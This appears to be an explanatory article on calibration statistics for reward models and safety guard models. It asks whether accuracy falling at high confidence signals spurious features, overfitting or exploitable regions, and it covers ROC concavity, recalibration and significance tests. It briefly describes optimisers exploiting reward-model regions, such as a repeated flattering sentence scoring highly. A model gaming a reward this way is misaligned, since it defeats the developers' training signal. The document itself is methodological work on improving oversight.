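# Does accuracy that falls with confidence warn of faults in reward models and safety monitors?

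## What does it mean for accuracy to rise with confidence?

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that response the higher score. Developers then often use the scores to train another model. A monitor, often called a guard model, classifies prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, so that an operator can block harmful ones or pass them to a human reviewer.

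Reward models and safety monitors give each judgement a number that can serve as its degree of confidence, and the more confident judgements ought to be right more often. *WildReward* (2026), a paper on training reward models from people's everyday use of chatbots, requires this of a robust reward model, whose "prediction accuracy should correlate positively with its confidence". When a model does worse on its most confident judgements, it is natural to suspect a fault. The model may rely on features unrelated to the right answer, have overfitted its training data, or have regions that an optimiser could exploit.

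### Where a reward model's confidence comes from

The developer Skywork publishes a demonstration of its reward models that uses an arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits them all equally with her two siblings. One response divides nine apples by three people and gets three each. The other leaves Jane out, divides by two and ends up at four. The 27-billion-parameter model scores the right answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5. The 8-billion-parameter model scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875.

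So the same correct answer earns about half a point from one model and nearly fourteen from the other. That difference means nothing, because reward models of this type rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between the two scores, or margin, matters. Adding 100 to every score therefore changes no probability, and a single score is not a probability. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, while margins of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. On the apple sum, the larger Skywork model has a margin of about 9.06, which, read literally, means one error in some 8,600 such pairs. The smaller model's margin of 22.9 would mean an error rate too low to check, less than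 one in eight billion.

Why should the margin behave like a confidence at all? The answer lies in the training loss, which is the average of −log P(picked response preferred to rejected response). Take a group of similar pairs in which people prefer A a share q of the time, and suppose the model gives all of them the margin m. Write σ(m) for 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The average loss is then

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m)),

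which is smallest when σ(m) = q. If people choose A four times out of five, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A wider margin would cost more on the one dissenting choice than it saved on the other four. Mistakes with wide margins are very expensive: a margin of 5 costs about 0.007 if it points the right way and about 5.007 if it points the wrong way. Training therefore favours wide margins only where people's choices are close to unanimous. This holds for the training pairs. Nothing in the loss guarantees it for new ones.

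This property matters when the scores will be used as rewards, which is why Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked accuracy against the margin in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the human choice, which can itself be flawed. For example, the team found that its crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

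### Where a monitor's confidence comes from

Suppose a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) use this exchange in *Llama Guard* to illustrate the monitor they built at Meta. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it counts as criminal planning.

Llama Guard is itself a language model, and its output must begin with either "safe" or "unsafe". Each is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces in one step. Before producing a token, the network assigns a raw number, a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep just the two logits that matter and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

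p = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe)))

If the network gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.08, and spreads the rest over irrelevant words, then p = 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The monitor's verdict is "unsafe" when p is above 0.5, and its confidence is the probability of its verdict, max(p, 1 − p). A text with p = 0.03 gets the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.97. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on training monitors to cope with unfamiliar formats, defines confidence the same way.

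Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z(unsafe)) gives 1/(1 + exp(z(safe) − z(unsafe))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with logits in place of rewards. A reward model compares two responses and a monitor compares two verdicts on one text, but in both cases a wider gap between the two scores means higher confidence. A drawback of using max(p, 1 − p) as the monitor's confidence is that texts with p = 0.03 and p = 0.97 both get a confidence of 0.97, so missed harms are mixed with false alarms.

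Some monitors give confidence scores that barely vary, which leaves almost nothing to plot accuracy against. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a monitor that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

### The accuracy curve and selective accuracy

When confidence varies, we can sort the judgements by confidence, divide them into bins and calculate the share that are correct in each bin. Plotting that share against confidence gives the accuracy curve, which is closely related to what weather forecasters call a reliability diagram. A fall is a stretch of the curve where accuracy decreases as confidence increases.

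Operators often look instead at selective accuracy, the accuracy over all judgements at or above a confidence threshold. They let the model decide those cases and send the rest to a person or a slower system. Na's own monitor, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, errs on 17.2% of all cases but on only 5.5% of the more confident half. Its error rate on the less confident half must therefore be about 29%.

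An invented example shows the difference between the two quantities, which are easy to confuse. A model makes 1,000 judgements, split into four bins of 250.

| Confidence | Accuracy in the bin | Selective accuracy from this bin upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.738 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.783 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.815 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.780 |

The accuracy curve rises to 0.85 and then falls to 0.78. Selective accuracy also rises, from about 0.74 to 0.815, and then falls to 0.78. An operator who keeps only the most confident quarter of judgements therefore gets lower accuracy than one who keeps the top half.

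Raising the threshold splits the judgements into those the operator drops, with accuracy d, and those the operator keeps, with accuracy k. Selective accuracy was a weighted average of d and k before the change and is k after it, so it rises only if d is below k. In the last step of the table, d is 0.85 and k is 0.78, so selective accuracy falls.

With the same four accuracies in a different order (0.60, 0.78, 0.72, 0.85), the accuracy curve falls in the middle, from 0.78 to 0.72. Selective accuracy runs 0.738, 0.783, 0.785, 0.850 and never falls, because the strong top bin makes up for the weak one beneath it. A fall into the top bin always shows up in selective accuracy, but a fall lower down may not, so the common plot of accuracy against a rising threshold can miss it. *WildReward* reports steady improvement as pairs whose margin lies below a rising threshold are filtered out. That is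 an improvement in selective accuracy, and the accuracy curve could still fall somewhere.

### Accurate, calibrated, and right about its own errors

*WildReward* uses the word "calibrated" for a model whose accuracy goes up with its confidence. Calibration in the strict sense asks for more. It is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so that judgements made at 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In the table, the lowest bin is perfectly calibrated, the bin at 0.80 is underconfident by five points and the top bin is overconfident by seventeen. (Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps over the bins.)

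Overall accuracy is a separate property. The model in the table is right on 74% of its judgements, but that figure doesn't show how the errors are spread across confidence levels. Ranking is separate too. A model ranks its judgements well when it gives higher confidence to those more likely to be right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures ranking against an ideal ordering in which every correct judgement comes before every wrong one. Under that ordering, the most confident half of the 1,000 judgements would all be correct, whereas the model is right on 81.5% of its most confident half.

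Calibration, ranking and accuracy that rises with confidence are different properties. A model that assigns 0.74 to every answer and is right 74% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't rank the answers, and its accuracy curve is a single point. A model with confidences of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.85 is very overconfident, but its accuracy still rises at every step. Overconfidence therefore doesn't imply that accuracy falls as confidence rises. Perfect calibration over a range of confidences does rule out a fall in that range, because accuracy equals confidence there and the curve is the diagonal.

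Rabanser and Papernot point out that many recalibration methods cannot fix accuracy that falls with confidence, because they stretch or squeeze the confidence scale without reordering the judgements. Such a method moves the points of the accuracy curve sideways but doesn't change their heights. It doesn't improve selective accuracy either, since the most confident half still contains the same judgements. In their experiments with image classifiers of three sizes, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, made the confidences much better calibrated but barely narrowed the gap to the ideal ordering. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does reorder the judgements, narrowed it the most. *CALIBER* (2026), on training language models to report their confidence, even found a trade-off between calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones on questions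 that the models mostly got wrong.

A monitor's ability to score harmful texts above harmless ones is different from both calibration and the ability to rank its own errors correctly. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen monitors. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best on average at separating harmful from harmless texts, but it had an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.088 for the best-calibrated monitor.

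### Three faults that might bend the curve

A spurious feature correlates with the right label in the training data but does not make the label right. Lek and colleagues give the example of a monitor that has learned to react to the word "kill" and so may block "how to kill a mosquito". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of spurious features in reward models, including an answer's length, its position and its agreement with the user. One might expect such features to make accuracy fall at high confidence, because a strong cue moves the score a long way and produces a confident error when it misleads. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several monitors piece by piece, the score often jumped from low to nearly certain at a single short fragment.

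Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold in new data. A reward model might learn to favour answers that open with "Certainly" because the few such answers in its training pairs happened to win. Under the loss formula, this could produce confident errors. If a group contains three training pairs and all three went the same way, then q in the sample is 1, even though the true share might be 0.6. No finite margin then minimises the loss, so further training keeps widening the margin.

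An exploitable region is a set of poor inputs that the model scores highly and an optimiser can reach. For example, a reward model might give its top score to one flattering sentence repeated forty times. An optimiser selects for high scores, so the errors it finds tend to have wide margins, and one might hope to see some of them beforehand at the confident end of the curve. Bai and colleagues encountered serious failures when training pushed scores far upwards, but those scores were much higher than those in their calibration tests.

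All of these expectations require the test data to contain enough confident errors to outweigh the confident judgements that are right. Bai and colleagues describe errors that were too rare to do this. When someone asked how American presidential elections work, their preference models strongly favoured a polished account with mistakes in it over a response that admitted ignorance. The models may have relied on a spurious feature, treating polish as quality. Bai and colleagues suspect unfamiliar input, since a human wrote the bad response and the models had trained only on machine-written text. Their histogram of results contained just three confident errors of this sort. In a bin of 250 judgements with 98% accuracy, three more errors would lower accuracy to 96.8%, which may well still be the highest point on the curve.

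A fall in accuracy as confidence rises works as a warning sign only if it appears in faulty models and not in sound ones. For example, a model with a serious spurious feature must not show a steadily rising curve, and noisy labels or a small top bin must not produce a fall in a sound model.

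## What does forecast verification say about a curve that falls?

Meteorologists have long compared their probability forecasts with the weather that followed, and their standard plot for this is the reliability diagram. To draw one, a forecaster groups days by their forecast chance of rain, works out how often it rained in each group, and plots that frequency against the forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

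The method works for any event and any score. If the event is "this text is harmful" and the score is a monitor's probability of harm, the plot is the monitor's event probability curve, which shows the share of harmful texts at each score. If the event is "this judgement is correct" and the score is the model's confidence, the plot is the accuracy curve. Forecasters' findings about falling curves therefore apply to both.

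### The three parts of the Brier score

Forecasters often grade a set of forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (x − y)², where x is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25.

Suppose the forecasts take only a few distinct values. Write x_j for one of these values, n_j for the number of cases that received it and f_j for the frequency of the event among those cases. Let n be the total number of cases and b the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The score then splits exactly into three terms:

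Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (f_j − x_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (f_j − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term with f_j − x_j, called reliability, measures how far the curve lies from the diagonal, so smaller is better. The term with f_j − b, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. It lowers the score, so larger is better. The remaining term, b(1 − b), is called uncertainty, and no forecaster can change it.

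A hypothetical monitor scores 1,000 texts, giving 200 texts each of the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The shares of harmful texts in these groups are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, so the curve falls at the highest score. Half of all the texts are harmful, which makes the uncertainty 0.25. Reliability is 0.012 and resolution is 0.068, so the Brier score is 0.012 − 0.068 + 0.25 = 0.194.

Recalibration can repair only the reliability term. Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix a weather forecast's reliability but cannot improve its resolution. If the operator replaces each of the monitor's scores with the observed share of harmful texts, the reliability term drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.182, while resolution stays at 0.068. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the same kind of split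 exists for other strictly proper scores, on which a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. The logarithmic loss used to train reward models is one of these scores.

The correction reverses the order of two groups of texts at the top of the scale. Texts that scored 0.9 now get 0.7, and texts that scored 0.7 now get 0.8. Full recalibration requires this kind of reversal wherever a curve falls.

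### A fall puts a dent in the ROC curve

A monitor's operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The hit rate is the share of harmful texts flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the operator lowers the threshold from the strictest setting to the most lenient. The invented monitor's curve has five straight segments.

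| Threshold | Share harmful at this score | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Slope of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. This ROC curve isn't concave, because its slope rises from 2.33 to 4 before it comes down. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the ROC curve is concave if and only if the event probability curve never falls.

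The proof uses the slope of the ROC curve. Let f₁(x) be the density of scores among harmful texts and f₀(x) the density among harmless ones. When the operator lowers the threshold from x by a tiny amount dx, the hit rate grows by f₁(x)dx and the false alarm rate by f₀(x)dx. The slope at that point is therefore f₁(x)/f₀(x), the likelihood ratio. Lowering the threshold moves the operator right along the curve, so the slope never increases from left to right exactly when the likelihood ratio never decreases as the score rises.

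It remains to link the likelihood ratio to the share of harmful texts. Write P(x) for the share that are harmful among texts with score x. By Bayes' rule,

P(x)/(1 − P(x)) = b/(1 − b) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

The left side is the odds of harm, which go up whenever P(x) goes up. Since b/(1 − b) is a constant, P(x) rises and falls together with the likelihood ratio, and the proof is complete. Gneiting and Vogel proved the same result for scores that take separate values, as in the table. There the base rate is 0.5, so each slope simply equals the odds of harm in its bin: 0.8/0.2 = 4, for example. (Machine learning papers often call a concave ROC curve "convex", and medical ones call it "proper".)

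The theorem also covers the accuracy curve if we treat "this judgement is correct" as the event and confidence as the score. The hit rate is then the share of correct judgements above the operator's confidence threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of errors above it.

Forecasters usually use the reliability diagram and the ROC curve for different purposes. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) use the reliability diagram to judge calibration and the ROC curve to judge discrimination, the ability to tell events from non-events. The ROC curve does not measure calibration, since any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves it unchanged. A fall in the reliability curve is unusual because it is visible in both plots.

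### A change of base rate cannot create a fall

Harmful texts may make up half of a test set but only a small fraction of real traffic. If the scores of harmful texts keep the same distribution, and so do the scores of harmless texts, the likelihood ratio at each score stays the same. The new base rate then multiplies the odds at every score by the same constant, so it cannot change which scores have higher odds than others.

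Suppose the share of harmful texts drops from 50% to 5%. The odds of harm in each bin shrink by a factor of 19, and the harmful shares in the five bins become 0.006, 0.022, 0.073, 0.174 and 0.109. The scores are now badly calibrated, since a score of 0.7 means a 17% chance of harm. But the curve still rises over the first four bins and falls at the last. A change in base rate alone can't create or remove a fall in an event probability curve.

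The condition about distributions is strong. If real users send different kinds of harmful text from those in the test set, the likelihood ratios may change, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. The guarantee also does not cover an accuracy curve that mixes a monitor's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because the base rate affects how the two combine.

### Why it is irrational to trust the order of such a score

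Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues (2010), who judged that the direct use of a score with a non-concave ROC curve "must be considered irrational" and is unethical in medical decisions.

For example, suppose the invented monitor's operator can accept false alarms on 12% of harmless texts. A threshold of 0.9 reaches that limit and catches 28% of the harmful texts. The operator would do better to flag a random 60% of the texts that score 0.7 or more, which keeps the false alarm rate at 12% but catches 36% of the harmful texts.

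The operator does better still by reversing the order of the two scores. Flagging every text that scores 0.7 and a random third of those that score 0.9 keeps the false alarm rate at 12% and raises the hit rate to about 41%. *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (Ghosal and Chen, 2024) likewise describes non-concave curves as suboptimal under decision theory, because better points are available.

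The loss arises only if the operator's threshold lies within the range of scores where accuracy falls. The fall can therefore hurt an operator who acts only on the most confident verdicts. With a threshold of 0.7, however, the monitor flags both of the top groups, so their order makes no difference.

### Isotonic regression flattens a fall

Isotonic regression is a common way to recalibrate a score. It fits the curve closest to the data, in squared distance, among all curves that never fall. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, goes through the bins in order and merges neighbours whenever the right one is lower than the left.

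On the invented monitor's five equal bins, the algorithm starts from 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The first four values rise, but the fifth is lower than the fourth, so the algorithm replaces the last two with their average, 0.75. The merged bin is still above its left neighbour, 0.6, so the algorithm stops at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75.

One merge can lead to another. If the last bin had been 0.3, the average of the last two would have been 0.55, which is below the 0.6 in the bin before them. The algorithm would then have merged all three at 0.567. When bins differ in size, it weights the average by the number of cases. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, applied the algorithm to a radiologist's ratings of lesions in mammograms on a scale from one to ten. It merged categories two to four into one category and six to eight into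 another, which left six categories and a concave ROC curve.

Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, proved that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is always the hull of the original one, meaning the original curve with straight lines drawn across its dents. For the invented monitor, isotonic regression removes the point at (0.12, 0.28) and leaves a straight line with slope 3 from the origin to (0.20, 0.60). The coin-tossing operator, with a false alarm rate of 0.12 and a hit rate of 0.36, is on that line because giving two groups the same score amounts to choosing between them at random.

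Isotonic regression therefore gets the benefit of the coin toss, but not the larger benefit of reversing the order. The Brier score is 0.183 after merging and 0.182 when each bin gets its own observed frequency. The difference is tiny here because the curve falls only slightly.

The reason to accept even a small loss is that a curve that is free to fall also fits noise in the calibration data. Berta and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on a public forest cover data set. They compared isotonic regression with a method that splits the scores into more and more bins and lets the curve rise or fall. With many bins, the unrestricted method overfitted the calibration set, while isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where its loss on new data was lowest.

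Tcheuko and Samuelson give a further reason, which applies to people. A radiologist who finds a lesion hard to see can at worst guess, and has no reason to rate diseased images systematically lower than healthy ones. Tcheuko and Samuelson therefore attribute any dents in a radiologist's ROC curve to small samples. This assumption is reasonable for a trained doctor, but it may not hold for a neural network, which could have learned a cue that indicates the wrong answer on some inputs.

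### The CORP diagram cannot show a fall

Reliability diagrams depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows this with daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days in 2016. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins looked drastically different.

Their solution, called CORP, draws the isotonic regression curve instead. The letters stand for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm determines the bins, so researchers have nothing to adjust. One of the forecasts for Niamey came from the European weather centre, which runs 52 versions of its model. CORP gave all forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 the same recalibrated chance of rain, 12.5%, and all those from 21/52 to 42/52 a chance of 48.1%.

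CORP also splits the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The European forecast scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored. It separated wet days from dry ones quite well (discrimination 0.044), but its probabilities were badly off (miscalibration 0.066). Recalibration on the same days would have brought its score down to 0.200, better than the 0.206 that the best of the four methods scored without recalibration.

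CORP has a serious drawback for finding falls, because it draws any fall in the data, real or not, as a flat stretch. Dimitriadis and colleagues chose a curve that never falls partly because falling estimates are counterintuitive and "routinely being dismissed as artifacts by practitioners". The invented monitor would get a flat line at 0.75 for scores between 0.7 and 0.9. A monitor whose texts were harmful 75% of the time at both scores would get the same line, so the curve can't distinguish a reversed order from no difference in harm.

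CORP's summary figures barely show the fall either. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that CORP's miscalibration and discrimination equal the classical reliability and resolution when the observed frequencies never fall. When the frequencies do fall, the two versions differ, but for the invented monitor each differs by only 0.001. Its miscalibration is 0.011 and its reliability 0.012, while its discrimination is 0.067 and its resolution 0.068. A researcher who suspects a fall should therefore plot the raw bin frequencies beside the CORP curve, though sampling error will also cause some dips in the raw plot.

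### Temperature scaling leaves the order alone

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, the temperature T. Developers normally choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled data the model has not trained on, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared several recalibration methods and found temperature scaling the simplest and often the most effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* and other introductions recommend it for its simplicity.

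When a reward model compares two responses, or a monitor chooses between two verdicts, temperature scaling divides the gap between the two scores by T. With T = 2, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give confidences of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82 instead of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the confidences, so any fall in accuracy remains.

With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs a model is more confident about. Suppose a model gives one question the probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another 0.61, 0.195 and 0.195. It is slightly more confident about the second question. At T = 2, its top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.47, so it is now more confident about the first. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling preserves the order of the answers within each input, but this guarantees the same order of confidence between inputs only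 when there are two possible answers.

Platt scaling, an older, related method, also adds a constant to the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that temperature scaling for two classes is Platt scaling without this constant. Adding the constant can change which of a monitor's verdicts is more confident. Suppose the gap in favour of "unsafe" is −1 for one text and 1.5 for another. The monitor calls the first safe with a confidence of 0.73 and the second unsafe with 0.82. Subtracting 1 from both gaps changes the confidences to 0.88 and 0.62. The second text still has the higher harm score, but the monitor is now more confident about the first.

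This shift can therefore change the shape of the accuracy curve, but it cannot remove a fall in the event probability curve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that recalibration that never reverses the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from ties. By the concavity theorem, a strictly increasing correction leaves any such fall in place.

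Temperature scaling has roots in a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. As Mattei and Loureiro recount, Cox described one possible result as probabilities that "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". Changing the temperature can correct that problem, but when the curve falls, the pattern of variation is wrong.

### ECE cannot detect a fall

ECE, the most common single figure for calibration, ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy and weights the gaps by bin size:

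ECE = Σ (n_j/n) |accuracy_j − confidence_j|

This formula does not compare one bin with the next. For example, two models might each have judgements that fall into four equal bins, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Confidence | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model A is overconfident in every bin, but its accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Model B is underconfident in the lower two bins and overconfident in the upper two, and its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7 between the second and third bins. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in every bin of both models, so both have an ECE of 0.1.

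Perfect calibration rules out a fall, and a small ECE limits the size of one, but only loosely. If confidence rises from c₁ to c₂ while accuracy falls from a₁ to a₂, the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two bins must add up to at least (c₂ − c₁) + (a₁ − a₂). If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.85 as confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gaps total 0.15. If each bin holds only 2% of the judgements, these gaps add just 0.003 to the ECE. A model can therefore have a low ECE and still lose ten percentage points of accuracy where its confidence is highest.

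### What a real fall proves

If the curve would still fall with unlimited data, the order of the scores wastes information that the scores contain. In the invented monitor, a table of scores and observed frequencies is enough to show that a score of 0.7 is a stronger sign of harm than 0.9. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that replacing each score with its true event probability is the best possible recalibration under any proper scoring rule. The best recalibration must therefore fall wherever the curve falls.

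In practice, the table must be built from limited data, so reversing part of the order is risky. *Repairing concavities in ROC curves* (2005) reports encouraging results from such reversals on 23 public data sets. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, a version with two validation folds significantly improved results on more than half of the data sets and worsened them on only one.

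A reliability curve can show no fall even when the model's scores leave out most of the relevant information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two groups of equal size, where the event has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A model that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gave each case its group's probability would have a Brier score of 0.09. The reliability diagram does not show this difference of 0.16.

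The theorem also doesn't identify the cause of a fall. The most widely used statistical model of ROC curves assumes that the scores of events and non-events each follow a bell curve. Gneiting and Vogel point out that the ROC curve is then concave only if the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose harmless texts have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while equally many harmful texts have an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The share of harmful texts peaks at about 0.80 for a score of 1.33, then drops to 0.67 at a score of 2 and to 0.06 at 3. It drops because the scores of harmful texts vary less than those of harmless ones. A monitor that reacted to a misleading word could produce the same curve.

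## When is a fall only an artefact of the data?

The ROC theorem describes the curve that unlimited data would give. In practice, researchers estimate an accuracy curve from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled judgements, and the estimated curve can fall even when the model's confidence is sound. The cause may be chance, a poor choice of bins, wrong labels, or a plot that mixes a monitor's "safe" verdicts with its "unsafe" ones.

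### Small bins often fall by chance

Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of its most confident comparisons and on 94% of those just below, so its true curve rises. A researcher tests it on 40 comparisons in the top bin and 400 in the bin beneath. The standard error of the difference between the two measured accuracies is

√(0.95 × 0.05/40 + 0.94 × 0.06/400) ≈ 0.036

The true difference of 0.01 is 0.27 standard errors, so the measured curve falls in about 39% of such tests by the normal approximation, or about 35% by an exact binomial calculation. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the top bin, where a single error changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The expected number of errors there is two, and a third is usually enough to make the measured curve fall.

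Detecting a small fall that really exists takes far more data. If accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.93, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it only if each bin holds about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07)/0.02² ≈ 2,200

judgements. For a drop of ten points, from 0.95 to 0.85, about 140 per bin are enough.

The extreme case is a curve without bins, where nearly every judgement has its own confidence value. The observed accuracy at each value is then either 0 or 1, so the curve falls if even one error has higher confidence than a correct judgement. This is why Dimitriadis and colleagues write that the condition for a concave ROC curve is "hardly ever" met in empirical data. Their examples are solar flare forecasts from four institutions, including the best of the four, a well-calibrated American forecast. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver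 Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) likewise treats dents, where the curve is not concave, as typical of raw ROC curves. A dent in a raw ROC curve is therefore very weak evidence of a fault.

### Testing a fall against the best non-falling curve

*Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) introduced consistency bars, which show how much scatter to expect if the stated confidences are true. A computer randomly marks each judgement "correct" with a probability equal to its confidence, and "wrong" otherwise, then calculates each bin's accuracy. After many repetitions, the range that holds, say, 99% of a bin's simulated accuracies becomes its consistency bar. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) tests the bars on an artificial forecast that is reliable by construction, and all the forecast's points lie within them.

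Consistency bars test calibration, however, and an overconfident model's points can all lie below their bars even though its accuracy rises throughout. To test for a fall, the simulation should start from the assumption that the true curve never falls. Isotonic regression supplies the non-falling curve that fits the data best, and the test then has four steps:

1. Record the largest drop between neighbouring bins in the raw accuracy curve, and fit the isotonic curve to the same data.
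2. Keep the confidence of every judgement, but draw a new result for it, using the isotonic curve as the probability of being correct.
3. Bin the simulated results in the same way and record their largest drop.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the simulated drop is at least as large as the real one.

The methods needed are standard. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives a resampling algorithm for consistency bands and describes calibration tests that use the same resamples. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate results from the isotonic curve to put confidence bands around it.

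The same test works for an event probability curve, with "harmful" in place of "correct". The invented monitor from the previous section had 200 texts in each bin, and the share of harmful texts fell from 0.8 in the second-highest bin to 0.7 in the highest. Isotonic regression puts both bins at 0.75, which gives the difference between them a standard error of 0.043. A drop of 0.10 or more then occurs in only about 1% of simulations, so chance is a poor explanation. With 40 texts per bin and the same shares, a drop that large would occur in nearly one simulation in five.

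When bins differ in size, it is better to measure each drop in standard errors, because otherwise the smallest bin dominates the result. When the true curve is nearly flat, some of the upward steps in the isotonic curve are noise. The simulated falls are then too rare, so the test reports a fall as real too often. Repeating the test with one constant accuracy for all bins gives a stricter check.

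Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. The same caveat applies here, because safety test sets often contain many versions of one prompt. Suppose 400 judgements consist of 100 prompts in four near-identical versions, and the monitor always gets all four right or all four wrong. The data then carry only as much information as 100 independent judgements, and the true standard error is twice the calculated one. In that case, the simulation should draw one result per prompt.

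### More bins mean more false alarms

If the true curve is flat and the ten bins are equal in size, every ordering of the ten measured accuracies is equally likely, apart from ties. The chance that they rise from each bin to the next is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million, so a researcher who looks for any fall between neighbouring bins will almost always find one.

Significance tests on each pair of neighbours reduce this problem but don't remove it. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, warns that among a hundred bins with 95% intervals, about five intervals will miss by chance. Ten bins have nine pairs of neighbours. If the nine tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off 37% of the time. (Neighbouring pairs share a bin, so the real figure differs somewhat.)

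One remedy is to divide the significance level by nine. Another is to use the simulation above, which accounts for the search by finding the largest drop in every simulated curve. A researcher who cares only about the top of the curve can instead choose one comparison before seeing the results, such as the top tenth of judgements against the next tenth.

### What the choice of bins can and cannot do

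Sorting judgements into bins by confidence cannot by itself make expected accuracy fall. If the true curve never falls, each judgement in a higher bin is at least as likely to be correct as any judgement in a lower bin, wherever the borders are. But bins can hide a real fall. Suppose four groups of 100 judgements, in order of increasing confidence, have accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.94. Merging them in pairs gives 0.85 and 0.89, which hides the fall from 0.90 to 0.84. The choice of bins also determines how much noise is visible.

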